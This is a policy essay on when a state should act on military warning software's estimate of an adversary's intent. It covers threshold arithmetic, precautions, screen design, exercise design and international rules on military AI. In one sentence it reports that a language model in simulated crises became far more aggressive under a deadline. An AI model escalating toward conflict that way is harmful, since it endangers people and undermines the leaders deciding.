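If the attack is real, dispersing the aircraft prevents nearly as much loss as striking first, because a strike would miss some launchers and start the war anyway. If there is no attack, dispersing does a thirtieth as much harm as striking. If the probability of attack is 10%, State A should therefore disperse its aircraft rather than strike.

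Leaders may be reluctant to assign a numerical score to a war, but they can judge how much worse it would be to fail to act before an attack than to act when no attack was coming. If the probability of attack is 10%, there are nine peaceful cases for every attack, so an action is worthwhile only if failing to act would be more than nine times as bad as acting wrongly. Dispersal meets this test because failing to disperse would be 19 times as bad as dispersing unnecessarily, but the strike does not, because failing to strike would be less bad than striking wrongly.

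Under the formula, the strike isn't justified anywhere in the 1% to 37% range around the estimate, so a commander can rule it out before the analysts settle their argument. Dispersal is justified above 5%, which the estimate reaches if State B uses about one exercise in 220 as cover for an attack. The analysts' disagreement about State B's habits matters only if some of them believe State B does this less often than that.

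Most dispersals ordered at a 10% probability will prove unnecessary. F may rise with each one, because State B can see where the aircraft go and crews may take the next warning less seriously.

Somebody always sets the threshold, even if nobody writes it down. A supplier who programs an alarm to sound at 60% has in effect decided that acting wrongly is one and a half times as bad as failing to act. That is a political judgement, and State A's leaders should make it before a crisis, separately for each action. A strike that meets the threshold could still be illegal, because the UN Charter prohibits the use of force with only a few exceptions.

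### What the precaution looks like to State B

The figure of 2 for a needless dispersal covers fuel, lost training and tired crews. It leaves out any reaction by State B, whose warning staff may interpret the departing aircraft as preparation for an attack.

Suppose a war that starts this way costs 60 points, the same as one that State A starts by mistake. If State B is only conducting an exercise, there might be a 1% chance that the dispersal frightens it into attacking. If State B has already dispersed its own launchers out of fear, the chance might be 8%. When State B is not preparing to attack, it is dispersing defensively in about 57% of cases and exercising in 43%, so the average chance is 5%. F rises from 2 to 5 (2 + 0.05 × 60), and the threshold for dispersing rises from 5% to nearly 12%, so dispersing is no longer worth it at 10%.

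With these figures and a 10% chance of attack, dispersal stops being worthwhile once its chance of provoking a war passes about 3.7%. No model or analyst can estimate that chance to within a few percentage points, so State A will often do better to look for a precaution that State B can't see. Keeping aircrews on base, with aircraft fuelled inside their shelters, might lose 1 point if needless and save only 15 if an attack came. That precaution is worthwhile once the chance of attack passes about 6%, so State A can take it at once.

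It can also wait a few hours for the night's satellite pass over the warhead store. Suppose that, if an attack is planned, there is a one-in-five chance it would come before the image arrives.

| What State A does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Disperses the aircraft now | 4.5 |
| Never disperses them | 3.8 |
| Waits for the image and disperses only if warheads are leaving | 2.8 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss here, and dispersing now would be better only if the chance of an attack before the image arrives were above about three in four. If the image shows warheads leaving, the threshold for dispersing rises to about 15%, because nearly all the remaining peaceful cases are ones in which State B is frightened. The estimate rises to 28%, so State A should disperse, but 28% is still far below the 60% that a strike would require.

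### Warning that outruns understanding

The formula shows why acting often takes less confidence than interpreting, as the RSIS commentary argues. An officer can order a precaution at 5% while having no idea why the brigade moved. The commentary warns that precautions can worsen the crisis. Extra surveillance can look like a search for targets. Talks with allies can convince the adversary that a coalition is forming against it, and a firm public statement can make it harder for either government to back down. The officer then has to interpret an adversary who is partly reacting to the officer's own precautions. Faster software makes this more likely because it leaves a government less time to test its explanations before acting visibly. Better sensors and responsible operators would not remove the problem.

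RSIS suggests that procedures should distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and commitments to allies. It also proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning: whether the response is visible to others, whether it can be reversed if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. For State A, the answers might look like this.

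| Response | Visible to State B | Reversible | Creates commitments | Narrows later options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the receiver, recall analysts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Keep crews on base, fuel aircraft in shelters | Barely | Yes, within hours | No | No |
| Disperse aircraft | Yes | Yes, within days | Few | Slightly |
| Move missile batteries to the border | Yes | Slowly | Some | Yes |
| Issue a public warning to State B | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
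| Ask allies to send forces | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Strike the brigade | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A staff could set a threshold for each row in peacetime. "Raise the alert" is a poor recommendation for software to give because it could mean the first, second or fourth row. The commentary offers reasoning and historical examples but no data on how often precautions make a crisis worse. Its advice is still easy to follow because most of the questions are about State A's own forces, which State A's officers know far better than State B's intent.

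### Rules around the estimate

Software should keep the assessment of intent apart from recommended actions. Combining the two on one screen, as Maven does, suits a campaign already under way. In a warning centre, a commander who sees a ranked list of strikes beside an estimate of intent may start choosing between strikes before deciding whether any strike makes sense. Mixing the two can also distort the estimate, because an analyst who wants the aircraft moved may be tempted to turn 10% into 20%. After the 1983 scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rightly wanted estimates to include the consequences of being wrong, but those consequences belong in M, where a leader can see and dispute them, and should not alter p.

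Before any irreversible step, State A should require evidence from a source independent of those that raised the alarm. Petrov, for example, had ground radars that could contradict his satellites. Raising the estimate from 10% to the strike threshold of 60% takes evidence 13.5 times as likely if State B is preparing to attack as if it is not. Seeing warheads leave the store is only about 3.4 times as likely, and a second photograph of the same trucks would add almost nothing. An adversary who knows about this rule can jam or deceive the second source, which is a reason to apply the rule only to the bottom rows of the table and to let commanders take reversible precautions on one source.

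Urgency is easy to exaggerate, and officers may hear that time is running out before anyone has calculated the deadline. In one set of simulated crises, a language model was far more aggressive when there was a deadline. The screen should show how much time remains and how the staff calculated it. Suppose State B's launchers could fire at 6:00 at the earliest and State A's aircraft need 90 minutes to disperse, so the commander must give the order by 4:30. If a satellite image is due at 3:00, the commander can wait for it and still have 90 minutes to decide. Without this calculation on the screen, someone is likely to press for a decision at midnight, hours before one is needed.

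The list of options should include contact with the adversary, because software built to rank military responses may leave it out. State A could ask State B what the brigade is doing, but State B would answer "an exercise" whatever its intent. A request for a concession is more informative, such as letting State A's military attaché watch the launchers at the announced range. Suppose State B would agree half the time if it were on exercise, 10% of the time if it were dispersing and 5% if it were preparing to attack. Agreement would lower the estimated probability of an attack from 10% to 2%. Refusal would raise it only to 13%, because a government dispersing its forces out of fear would probably refuse too.

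Contact also gives State A a chance to explain its own dispersal, which lowers the risk of provoking a war. But asking may reveal what State A's sensors can see, and an attacker who learns that surprise is gone may call off the attack or bring it forward.

The system should record dissent, including the dissenter's name, their probability and the assumption they dispute. The captain of the USS Sides was right about Iran Air 655 but kept his view to himself. Recording dissent isn't enough to change decisions, as the State Department's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed in 2002. Dissent has more effect if the commander must write a sentence in reply before any irreversible step. However, people may log routine disagreement to protect themselves, and then nobody will read the record.

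These rules rest on past crises and on arithmetic with invented costs. Nobody appears to have tested them together.

### The case against caution

A critic could fairly object that such rules make State A more likely to lose by delaying its response. In October 1973, Israel's one reliable warning came too late to mobilise the reserves, and an attacker counts on its victim waiting for another report. RSIS acknowledges that delay can carry unacceptable risks and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence.

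The threshold formula can also favour acting early. If a needless precaution would do little harm compared with missing an attack, State A should take it at a 5% probability of attack, far below the point at which most people would call an attack likely. In 1973, a "low" probability might not have reassured Israeli leaders if they had asked whether missing an attack would be nine times as bad as a needless partial mobilisation. A state can be cautious in interpreting an adversary and still protect its own forces quickly, at least through steps the adversary can't see.

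The objection about deterrence is harder to answer. If State B has not yet decided whether to attack, seeing State A's aircraft disperse may show it that surprise has failed and persuade it to hold back, as the deterrence model predicts. If this possibility raises M for the visible dispersal from 38 to 50, and F is 5 with the risk of provocation included, the threshold falls to about 9%, so dispersing at 10% is worthwhile again. A hidden precaution would protect the aircraft without deterring State B. The decision depends on whether a visible alert is more likely to frighten State B into attacking or to discourage it, and the historical record gives no rate for either.

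An adversary might also learn the thresholds and stay just below them. It could move one unit at a time, so that no single report justifies a response. Keeping the thresholds secret helps a little, but it helps more to look at the total change since the first movement as well as the latest report.

Requiring a second source, a written reply to every dissent and a telephone call to the enemy could also paralyse the staff, who might not finish these steps before missiles land. State A can reduce the delay by authorising the reversible actions in the table in advance, so that a duty officer can order them alone, and by keeping the slower rules for decisions that leaders would make anyway.

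Making waiting less dangerous is the most reliable way to give leaders more time to decide. If State A builds hardened shelters and spreads its aircraft across more airfields in peacetime, the benefit of striking first might fall from 40 points to 10. The threshold for a strike then rises from 60% to 86% (60 ÷ 70), and its leaders could be wrong about State B for longer with less risk. No improvement in the software would have the same effect, and the shelters and extra airfields would also help when the software is wrong.

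### Testing the whole arrangement

A crisis exercise could show whether this process works, from the list of explanations through the estimate and the screen to a commander's decision. No published exercise appears to have tested the full sequence against an adversary whose intent the staff had to judge. The US Navy's trial with eight expert teams in the 1990s came closest. The student experiment with imagined North Korean crises included a decision to strike but used mostly untrained participants and one kind of display. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes how little research there is on automation bias in armed forces.

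A useful first exercise would compare two screens. One would show a single alarm with a recommended action. The other would show the explanations, the range, the sources and the time remaining, and would apply the rules on independent sources and dissent. Staffs would work through crises of about an hour, some of which would end in an attack. Each staff would use both screens, in random order and on different crises.

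The study must be large enough to give reliable results, because staffs are few and results vary. To detect a fall in needless alerts from 50% to 30% of peaceful crises, the organisers would need roughly 90 peaceful crises with each screen. Measuring missed warnings to the same standard would take another 90 crises per screen in which an attack occurs. Thirty staffs could cover this by playing 12 crises each, three peaceful and three hostile with each screen. That would take each staff about two days, which is long for a study but short for a military exercise.

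Organisers should record more than who was right:

- needless alerts and missed attacks, counted separately
- the time from the first indicator to the decision
- the information the staff sought, such as whether anyone tested the receiver, waited for the satellite or contacted the adversary
- the severity of the response, using the rows of the table above

A staff that orders its crews to stay on base in every crisis would look alarmist if the organisers counted only alerts, but quite sensible if they took severity into account. Organisers should also withhold the outcomes until the end, because seeing so many attacks would distort the staffs' sense of the base rate.

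A second group of people should play the adversary from another room, with their own sensors aimed at State A. Organisers would tell them privately whether they are training, frightened or planning to attack. Each time State A takes a precaution, they would write down how likely they think State A is to attack them soon and how they intend to respond. This would produce estimates of how often dispersing aircraft provokes an attack and how often it deters one. State A needs both rates to judge whether to disperse its aircraft at a 10% chance of attack. The estimates would be rough, since players risk nothing and may escalate out of boredom or curiosity.

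CSET recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on, and educating them so that they can spot failures. In an exercise of this kind, the general who would order the dispersal should play that role. Staff officers standing in for a commander can test the screen but not the threshold for acting, because they may weigh the consequences quite differently. Organisers should also use a closed network and move no real forces, because the other side may be watching, as it was during Able Archer.

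### What the official rules require

As of late 2026, no international rule sets a threshold for acting on a machine's estimate of an adversary's intent. The closest requirements concern training, human control and weapons.

The United States launched the non-binding *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024. Provision G calls on states to train personnel who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision does not mention algorithm aversion, so an officer who ignores a sound warning would not put their state in breach of it. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as automation bias.

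Under other provisions, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be rigorously tested within them, and senior officials should oversee applications with serious consequences. Because there are too few crises to test estimates of intent, a state that took the testing provision seriously might have to limit decision-support software to forecasting observable events.

There is some dispute about how far the declaration reaches. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that international efforts have concentrated on AI used in fighting and have largely missed AI that informs the decision to go to war. It counts the declaration as an example because the declaration discusses weapon systems and the law that governs the conduct of war. But the declaration's definition of AI includes making predictions and generating recommendations, and covers purely digital applications,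 so warning software seems to fall under it. The paper's broader point still holds. Decision-support software looks harmless next to a weapon, governments keep their deliberations secret, and few want outside limits on how they decide to go to war.

Erskine and Miller see some international movement on military AI. The *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in Seoul, which 61 states supported, lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and a report followed in June 2025. Neither the blueprint nor the resolution is binding.

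GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the working draft of the group of government experts that conducts the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version stated that countries should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", where the May version had "detect, correct or mitigate". It also called for realistic simulations, training and interfaces that people can understand. These would all suit a warning system, but the draft covered only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator.

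The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The day before, Armenia's delegate had welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias that remained in the draft, according to the meeting transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The report's definition of an autonomous weapon refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the looser wording could cover sensors and analysis software merely because they might feed an autonomous weapon, which could oblige states to legally review them. The group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, State A's warning software could fall under the definition simply because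 its output can reach an automatic interceptor.

The text has little legal force in any case. Before its adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, as a United Nations transcript shows. A review conference followed in November, where most states favoured a binding agreement but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference agreed to keep working towards rules, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia kept it from ordering treaty negotiations.

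American policy has the same gap, since Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force only for autonomous weapons. US nuclear planning guidance from 2024 goes further by keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" should extend this requirement to warning estimates as well as the launch order. The United States, Britain and France made a similar pledge of human control in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

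A human in the loop is a weak safeguard if that person sees only what the software has prepared. Kahn warns that placing someone in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. State A could train every officer in line with provision G, keep a general in charge of every launch, and still give that general a screen showing only one red alarm and a ranked list of strikes.
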